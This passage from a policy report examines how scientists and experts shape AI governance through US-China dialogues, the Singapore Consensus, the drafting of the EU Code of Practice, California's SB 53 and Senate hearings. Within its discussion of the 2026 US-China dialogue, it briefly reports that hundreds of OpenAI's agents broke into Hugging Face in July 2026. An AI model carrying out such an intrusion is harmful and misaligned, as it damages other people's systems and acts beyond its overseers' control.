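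| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao | Red lines, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London | Announced June 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse that use AI |

The Oxford meeting took place shortly before the Bletchley summit. The participants wanted governments to restrain "reckless competition", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They also warned that AI might pose an existential risk, which most governments could agree with without committing to any specific action.

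The scientists were more specific in Beijing, where their red lines covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing them.

The Venice statement added a way to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross a red line. An international body would coordinate between countries and might later set standards and verify that each country was enforcing them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that one suggested penalty was to make market access depend on meeting the standards. The signatories also urged states to support AI safety institutes, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Governments had already begun to do this, and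 Britain had presented its own institute ten months earlier.

The Shanghai meeting ran alongside China's main annual AI conference. IDAIS says the meeting was about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during the visit. This is good evidence of access to officials, but nobody has published what the officials thought of the discussion.

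By the London dialogue, the focus had narrowed to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them. They also mentioned loss of control as a remaining challenge.

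AI models had become much better at hacking by then, which may fully explain the change. But misuse by criminals and terrorists is also the easiest part of the subject for rival governments to discuss, because none of them wants criminals and terrorists to have these capabilities. The scientists may have been adapting to what governments would accept, in which case governments were also influencing the scientists.

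### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together a similar group of people for the less contentious purpose of agreeing on what AI safety researchers should study. It hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. Max Tegmark of MIT, who contributed to the resulting report, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety.

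*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from AISI, the American standards agency NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several groups of academics. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the drafters tried to keep the points on which most participants agreed. The document came out on 8 May, less than two weeks after the meeting.

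It has three research areas, which follow the life of an AI system:

- **Risk assessment** covers tests of what a system can do and estimates of the harm it might cause, so that developers can decide whether to build or release it.
- **Development** covers specifying what the system should do, building it accordingly and checking the result.
- **Control** covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

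OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent people to the meeting. Euronews also lists the United States, China and the EU as represented, but doesn't distinguish government delegates from other experts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second edition, lists contributors from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry. It also lists people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the main American developers, whereas ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend the 2023 Geneva talks. No contributor is listed as working for the US government. All contributors took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their organisations to anything.

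The new edition also adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Societal resilience includes measures such as reporting incidents and patching vulnerable software faster.

The agreement should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, the first edition was meant to include topics that participants suggested, and a list that includes most suggestions doesn't require anyone to drop a preferred topic. A funding agency with money for five projects would still have to choose. Second, all four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee for the 2026 edition, so agreement in Singapore is not independent confirmation of agreement at IDAIS, although the Singapore group is much larger and includes more people from companies and governments.

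### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

The Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) resembles a regular seminar for officials. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, founded it in 2019. It brings together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States with experts from industry, civil society and universities, a mix known as Track 1.5. According to Brookings, the forum held nine dialogues in its first 18 months and had reached its twenty-ninth by March 2026. The twenty-ninth dialogue was about the tension between faster growth from AI and a fair distribution of the gains.

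The organisers send participants a background briefing beforehand. The briefing for 23 July 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, takes about 18 minutes to read and includes an account of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, which had ended about two weeks earlier. An official in Canberra or Ottawa who had not attended could read about the Dialogue and then ask six other governments how they saw it. This is mostly what Weiss calls conceptual use, since the briefing helps officials understand a situation before they have to decide anything.

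FCAI follows the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings publishes the briefings afterwards, sometimes with anonymous points from the discussion. In Brookings (2026), published with an April briefing on the many overlapping efforts to govern AI, participants agreed that fragmentation "can create challenges" without deliberate coordination. They also called transparency the foundation of voluntary frameworks, though few officials would have disputed either point before the meeting.

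The public summaries probably understate the forum's value, because the most useful remarks are likely to be ones that participants would not want published. For the same reason, outsiders have little evidence with which to judge its effect. China is not a member, so FCAI can help friendly governments exchange views on the divide with China but can do little to narrow it.

### Did unofficial talks prepare the official ones?

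People involved in Track 2 dialogues often claim that they laid the foundation for official talks between the United States and China. People on both sides make this claim, for instance in a Chinese commentary in China-US Focus. The evidence for it is much better for some episodes than for others.

The best-documented case concerns military talks rather than AI. China cut off direct military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the US side used Track 2 meetings to float ideas about how to resume the talks, at what level and on which topics. Officials then took the ideas into formal negotiations, and in 2023 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. Beran's account is first-hand, but it describes experts passing on the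 government's ideas, so it shows that Track 2 meetings can carry messages between governments, not that researchers changed either side's policy.

The case most relevant to AI is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same understanding by spring 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in Track 2 talks on military AI, says the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". The wording matches and the dialogue came first, which is better evidence than exists for most claims of influence, but Shanahan is crediting work he was part of. The United States had also stated this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so the dialogue could have helped persuade China or made a joint statement easier, but it can't be the source of the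 American position.

More than four years of Track 2 meetings were not enough to make the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, go well. Brookings wrote beforehand that its dialogue had worked discreetly, in part to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. Shortly after the talks, a participant in a Track 2 meeting told DefenseScoop (2024) that without Track 2 meetings, AI would probably not have been among the results of the leaders' meeting that led to the talks. Yet Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, has called the official talks "shambolic". The two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass blames poor diplomatic preparation, and outside experts could not have done that preparation for the two governments.

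The 2023 Geneva talks are harder to assess. People who were there told the *Financial Times* that policy proposals from the talks fed into discussions around the Bletchley summit. One said that the White House and the British and Chinese governments had known about the meetings. But these sources were anonymous, and the second meeting took place after Britain had fixed the summit's scope.

### The dialogue announced in September 2026

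Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new official dialogue on AI. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue had been established. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

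Some of the dialogue's aims resemble what Track 2 participants had recommended. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wrote before Trump's visit in May that the two countries should improve communication about major AI incidents and support joint discussions on testing. In November, Bessent said the dialogue's aims included a direct channel for incidents and an exchange of testing practices, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

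This is still weak evidence of influence. Rival powers have set up crisis lines for decades, so an American official could have thought of one without hearing the idea from a Chinese scholar. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress on global AI governance might only become possible after a crisis. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack could explain why an incident line seemed urgent in September, but not the agreement in May, which came before it.

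The choice of officials also makes a direct link with the Brookings dialogue less likely. That dialogue is about national security, while Bessent and He, who conducted the official talks, handle economic relations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchange as part of trade consultations. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue was closer to these officials' work, and its members had discussed proposals for more communication between the governments. Bessent described the new dialogue at a National Committee meeting in November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By then the decision had been made, so he was not seeking advice on it.

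The public record shows that experts called for official talks before they resumed and that some had suggested similar topics, but not that Bessent, He or either president acted because of these experts. A memo to Bessent citing the digital economy group's recommendations would be evidence of such influence, as would an account like Beran's from someone who worked on the 2026 talks.

### Whether the participants can speak for those who decide

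The usual objection to Track 2 dialogues is that participants cannot commit their governments and may not understand what their governments would accept. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tested part of this objection by polling two groups: people who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and people who worked on Track 2 meetings about AI safety. Both groups scored twelve possible topics for official talks by value and by the chance of real progress.

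The two groups largely agreed on the topics' value, but the former negotiators gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel doesn't report how many people answered, and former negotiators may be too pessimistic after years of failed talks. Still, the result suggests that experts who get on well with their foreign counterparts can overestimate what governments will agree to.

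Scientists and officials can also use the same words to mean different things. In July 2026 Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in a public speech, apparently for the first time. Scientists at IDAIS had been warning about this for nearly three years and may have influenced him, but DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that Chinese leaders may mean something wider by human control, including the preservation of human judgement and power in society. If so, Xi may have adopted the scientists' phrase without their specific concern about misaligned AI.

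"Unofficial" also means different things in the two countries. Several of the Chinese participants work at state-backed institutions, but their published views do not necessarily reflect government policy. Concordia AI says the same of the Chinese experts who wrote around the time of Trump's visit, though it thinks they help shape the debate inside China. An American participant may be entirely independent but have nobody in government who listens. Some Track 2 participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with their meetings than earlier administrations.

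Edelman thinks outside experts are useful because they are not the government and can explore ideas that officials could not safely raise. This is a good answer to the complaint that they can't make commitments, but exploring ideas doesn't help if no official takes them up. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, who takes part in economic talks that include AI, says that Track 2 needs some support from both governments to work. He thinks it can give governments more time and lay groundwork, but cannot replace leadership.

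Kimmel would rather governments ask experts directly. After the May meeting, the US government invited public comments on a new trade board with China, and Kimmel suggests doing the same for the AI talks. Researchers without government contacts could then take part, and their requests would be on the public record.

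## Academics as drafters of rules and witnesses before legislatures

Experts who advise on a particular rule leave a better public record than experts who meet in private. The record usually includes a published request, a list of names and a text that readers can compare with the final rule. Governments gave academics very different amounts of power in three recent cases. The European Union had them write a code for AI companies, California's governor asked them for a report on how to regulate AI, and the US Senate invited them to testify.

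Academics who draft a rule control its wording until someone more senior changes it. Those who write a commissioned report control which options legislators see first and which ones look respectable. Witnesses have neither kind of control and depend on a legislator to take up their ideas.

| | EU Code of Practice | California report | Senate "Oversight of AI" hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The European Commission's AI Office | Governor Gavin Newsom, after vetoing a bill | A Senate subcommittee |
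| Who chose the experts | The AI Office, from applicants | The governor | The subcommittee's leaders |
| What the experts produced | The full text of the code | Principles and policy options | Written and spoken testimony |
| What came of it | The Commission and member states approved the code in August 2025 | Several recommendations resemble parts of a 2025 law, SB 53 | The subcommittee's leaders proposed a framework that Congress did not enact |

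### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computational operations.

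The Code of Practice supplies practical details that the Act leaves out, such as which tests a company should run and which results are good enough. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way.

Legislators had planned only a supporting role for academics. The EU AI Act's article on codes of practice (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website) says that academics and independent experts, along with industry and civil society, "may support the process". According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first leaned towards drafting the code in private. After public and political pressure, it opened the process and put independent experts in charge of the working groups.

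The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) required applicants to have relevant expertise, the ability to manage a large drafting exercise, and no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They had to declare their interests, but the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations. The job was unpaid and required weekly work from September 2024 to April 2025, which favoured people whose university or foundation would keep paying them.

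The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs. Nine of them worked or studied at universities, three of these at Stanford, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Several had already advised other governments on the same subject:

- Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks, and one of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report.
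- Rishi Bommasani, who wanted the NeurIPS conference to organise scientific agreement on AI policy, was vice-chair for transparency.
- Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl had both helped to set up AISI in Britain.

These appointments meant that researchers could bring their ideas to Brussels themselves. The AI Office did not have to find a testing method in a journal if the person who knew it best was writing the draft. For the same reason, assumptions common among frontier AI researchers could enter the rules without much challenge from within the group.

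The 13 experts led four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, the reduction of those risks, and risk management inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the AI Office had received almost 430 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

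In each round, the chairs circulated a draft, participants discussed it online and had about two weeks to comment in writing, and the chairs then decided what to change, without a vote. Under the call, the final text was meant to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into effect convincingly, so the chairs had wide discretion.

They also answered to the AI Office, which was to propose the initial list of systemic risks and then assess the finished code together with the AI Board, the body representing the member states. If the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself.

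### What changed between the drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs said they had mainly followed the provisions of the Act, and they added open questions to guide feedback. The second draft came five weeks later, on 19 December. In an opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged that with so little time they had concentrated on clarifications and added detail. Participants had until 15 January to respond, a period that included the Christmas holidays.

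The main dispute was over which risks companies would have to assess. In the second draft, the chairs separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess, from "additional risks for consideration", which they could leave out. Large-scale illegal discrimination was at first on the compulsory list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had each used identical wording to ask member states to move it to the optional list. The chairs did so in the third draft, published on 11 March 2025.

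The rules on copyright changed in a similar way. The earlier drafts would have required companies to check whether datasets obtained from others respected copyright. The third draft only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright also became a duty to make reasonable efforts. Google and Microsoft had objected that the original measures would reverse the burden of proof.

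Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, attributes these changes to lobbying. The order of events fits that explanation, but the chairs also had a legal reason to take discrimination off the compulsory list. The Act links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much older and simpler programs can also discriminate against job applicants, so on a strict reading this risk is not specific to advanced models.

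The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought this reading was too strict. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points to the Act's preamble, which gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament also objected. In a letter quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on.

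The AI Office's documents don't settle whether a systemic risk must be linked to advanced capabilities. Its 2024 call summarised the definition of systemic risk as a list of alternatives, so foreseeable harm to fundamental rights could apparently qualify without that link. The chairs later described the link as the "core component" of the definition. The choice between these readings largely determined whether companies had to look for discrimination. The chairs made that choice while explaining an existing law, but it was at least partly political.

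The chairs shared this responsibility with the AI Office and the AI Board, which, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* explains, had to make sure that the code covered the Act's obligations. Several chairs had worked on frontier risks for years and might have preferred the strict reading even if no company had asked for it. The drafts show that the companies got what they wanted on this point, but not whether the chairs would have made the same choice without them.

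### Who could talk to the drafters

Companies and civil society groups each complained that the process favoured the other. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and soon announced it would not sign the code.

Google was right about the numbers, since the AI Office had approved almost 400 organisations and only a few dozen of them built general-purpose models. But those few had their own workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, nearly half of the invitation list, 15 companies, was American.

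The other organisations took part in large online meetings. Most participants could not unmute or use a chat, and they had to submit questions in advance through an app where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. It had promised to share minutes of the company workshops with everyone, but people involved told the campaigners it had not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, withdrew from the process.

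Much of this account depends on anonymous interviews, and the Commission disputed its conclusion. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a spokesman who denied any "structural favouring" and said that the same channels were open to everyone. This claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which offered companies the workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

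There is a reasonable case for the workshops, since the companies would have to follow the code and know best whether a test can be run on an unreleased model. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not obliged the AI Office to include civil society. The case would be stronger if other participants had received the minutes and been able to respond to the companies.

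To support the drafting, the AI Office also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the Brussels think tank that co-founded the Forum for Cooperation on AI. Wavestone helped French companies adopt a Microsoft AI product, and Intellera's owner, Accenture, worked with several model developers. The think tank's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

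People who dealt with the contractors said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the chairs. A chair with more than 400 submissions to read will rely heavily on a good summary, so this work could affect the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in June 2025 campaign groups were preparing a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

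By then the code, due on 2 May, was late. In April the Commission had confirmed receiving a letter from the US government that criticised the draft. The chairs worked on the last version in private. At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed in an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that only a few leading American companies had seen the newest text. Nemitz had just retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Oueslati worked on the Act at The Future Society, a think tank.

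They thought officials had made a tactical mistake by judging success by how many companies signed. Any large developer could then demand changes by threatening not to sign. This pressure may have limited the independent drafters more than the workshops did, because their text would have looked like a failure if the companies it was meant for had rejected it.

### What the drafters decided

The Commission received the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's title page names nine of the 13 experts.

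A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. In it, the company defines tiers for each risk and describes the protections a model would need at each tier. For example, it might set one tier for a model that can explain published research on viruses and a higher one for a model that can guide a novice through growing them. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

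The company then runs light tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. In the full assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the model again. It reports these steps to the AI Office.

Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

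The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Few academics who advise governments get so much of their own wording into an official document. However, the wording binds only the companies that signed, and it was subject to several months of pressure from companies and governments.

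The European Commission gave two accounts of who shaped its code of practice for general-purpose AI, each partly true and suited to its audience. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) attributes the code to "13 independent experts", which lends it scientific authority. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, told companies that AI "stakeholders" had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs".

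The nine experts wrote the text for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy. The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it, but might cover hundreds within a few years. Duties that suit a very large developer could be excessive for the hundredth company covered. The experts had told the AI Office this "clearly and repeatedly", but only the Commission could change the threshold or say how it would enforce the rules.

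They also asked for regular updates to the code, perhaps every two years, and a channel for employees to report dangers. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit more like AISI, which pays technical staff unusually well and actively seeks them out. The experts had drafted the text of the code, but they could only advise on the threshold, the budget and enforcement, as witnesses do. The Commission was free to ignore their page of requests.

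### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also gives scientists a role after the rules are written, through a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones pose a systemic risk. In March 2025 the Commission adopted rules that set the panel's size at up to 60 members, and it invited applications that June.

The panel's most unusual power is the "qualified alert", which it can send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or meets the conditions for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. The alert must give reasons. The Commission can then ask the company for information or evaluate the model itself, but it does not have to.

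The panel cannot write rules or give companies orders. But its alerts are harder to overlook than an academic paper because they have their own legal status and go to the authority that can investigate. Suppose members find a way to make a released model give working instructions for attacking a power grid. Without the panel, they could publish the finding and hope that an official read it.

The panel has had little time to use this power, because the part of the Act that grants it began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The AI Office could also enforce the rules on new models from that date. The panel's first alerts will help show how much influence it has, especially if the AI Office declines to act on one.

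### California's commissioned report

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general would have been able to sue them over catastrophic harm.

Prominent academics disagreed about the bill. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig urged the state to adopt it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would harm university research, small companies and developers who share their models openly. Developers might stop sharing a model, for example, if the law held them responsible for what strangers later did with it. Li had co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz,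 a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though small models might be dangerous too, and he wanted rules that followed the evidence more closely. At the same time, he announced that Li, one of the bill's best-known academic opponents, would take a leading part in helping the state develop such rules. She would work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former judge of California's supreme court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Unlike the EU, California did not hold an open call for applicants.

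The three leaders worked with about 20 other researchers, two of whom, Bommasani and Anka Reuel, were then also vice-chairs of working groups for the EU's code. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report drew lessons from earlier cases such as tobacco, where companies had known about harms long before the public did, and recommended ways for governments to get better information from AI developers. It did not support or oppose any particular bill.

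Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Three of the group's recommendations can be compared with both bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | The working group's recommendation | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Developers report to the attorney general within 72 hours | A government reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; the public can report too |
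| Outside assessment | Independent audits every year from 2026 | More independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators; no compulsory audits |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection that may go beyond reports of lawbreaking | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks and report a grave danger |

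The final law matches the report most closely on incidents, which developers must report and members of the public may report. The official record also supports the claim of influence. Wiener expanded SB 53 in July, a few weeks after the report came out, and said that he was following its recommendations. Newsom credited the group's work when he signed the law. These statements by the two politicians most responsible for the law are more direct evidence than there is in the EU's case, where the companies' role in particular changes has to be inferred.

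But politicians have their own reasons to name an expert source. SB 1047, which Wiener wrote before the working group existed, already contained all three ideas in some form. He had also put whistleblower protections into SB 53 by the end of February 2025, before the group published its draft. The group cannot have suggested those protections, but it may have helped them survive.

The group may have mattered most to Newsom. He could hardly sign a bill like the one he had vetoed without explaining what had changed, and a report from experts he had chosen gave him an explanation. In Weiss's terms, that would be partly a symbolic use of research, but the report would also have affected the law if Newsom would otherwise have vetoed SB 53.

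Legislators did not adopt everything the working group recommended. A summer version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They also left out the legal protection for outside testers. The working group had been sceptical of using company size to decide which companies to regulate, but SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

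The group had influence because it defined what a moderate bill would look like. After the report, legislators could cite the governor's own experts in support of more transparency, but not in support of compulsory shutdown controls. The group had no control, however, over how the legislature turned its options into clauses. "Independent evaluation" could mean a yearly audit or a paragraph on a company's website, and the legislature chose something much closer to the second.

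### Witnesses before the US Senate

A witness at a hearing usually speaks for a few minutes and then answers legislators' questions. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied these exchanges in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered journalism, election deepfakes, general rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. In total, 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony.

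Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation. She then divided the testimony into passages of one to six lines, grouped these into themes, and wrote notes on recurring understandings of AI. The method suits the study of shared assumptions, which people often don't argue for explicitly. But it depends a good deal on her judgement, and she illustrates each theme with quotations without counting how often it appeared.

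| Affiliation, based on Leach's list | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | 8 |
| Universities (three of the seven also with present or past industry ties) | 7 |
| News media and broadcasting | 3 |
| Other people with technology industry experience | 2 |
| State government | 1 |

Leach concludes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but this depends on how one counts them. Thirteen of the 21 had some present or past tie to the industry, but only eight spoke simply as company representatives, compared with seven academics. She also writes that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which does not match her own list. No witness came from a trade union or a civil rights organisation.

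The first assumption she identifies is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that future systems might help with climate change and cancer but that current ones could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. Academics could be just as enthusiastic. Russell estimated that general AI, if built, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

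Another assumption was that nobody can stop AI. A senior Nvidia scientist said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. Leach also found what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies protect American values and that strict rules would help China.

Russell and Bengio are the best test of what an academic witness can achieve, because they had great scientific prestige and direct access to Blumenthal, the senator in charge, who cared about the subject. Both had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, their most important request, and both testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal acknowledged there that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

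It is harder to show that the senators learned these assumptions from the witnesses. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, months before the Nvidia scientist did. Senators also read the news, and worries about China were common in Washington long before ChatGPT. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found executives promoting the same idea of privacy as individual control in more than 15 hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. Repetition on that scale could plausibly influence legislators, but six hearings with mixed panels are weaker evidence of influence.

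Leach also regards current AI as extractive and doubts many of its promised benefits, so she tends to attribute optimism to industry influence. She underrates the senators' willingness to regulate. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Altman and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, had both called for a new agency at the first hearing. The framework shows that testimony can contribute to a proposal, although neither the company head nor the academic can take sole credit because they agreed on the idea. Congress never enacted the framework.

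The Senate's AI Insight Forums included more experts than the hearings but left a less complete public record. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues held nine of these closed meetings between September and December 2023, with more than 150 participants. The first had 22 guests, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and the president of the AFL-CIO. Many participants submitted written statements that the public could read, but the discussions, unlike the hearings, had no public transcripts.

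In May 2024, the four senators published a policy "roadmap" based on the forums. Its clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, which universities and companies could both welcome. On most questions of regulation, the senators encouraged the existing committees to consider legislation. A researcher who had argued for compulsory testing in one of the closed forums would have had to argue for it again as a witness before a committee.

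## Fellowships, secondments and funding

Researchers who join a senator's staff, a ministry or the White House can influence a decision over months, while a witness at a hearing has only minutes. Those on a senator's staff can also help write bills. Philanthropic foundations have paid for many of these placements, and critics ask whether the researchers serve the government or their funders.

### Routes into government

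Under a fellowship, an outside organisation pays someone to work in a government office for a limited time. Under a secondment, a university or think tank lends an employee to the government. Governments can also hire researchers directly.

| | Fellowship | Secondment | Direct hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Horizon fellows in Congress | Benjamin Buchanan at the White House | Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce |
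| Who pays | Horizon, from donations | Georgetown University, which the government reimburses | The British government |
| Who supervises | The host office | Senior White House staff | The taskforce's leaders |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policies | Federal ethics rules | The department's usual policy, plus rules on later jobs |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 US law, makes many of these arrangements possible. It lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

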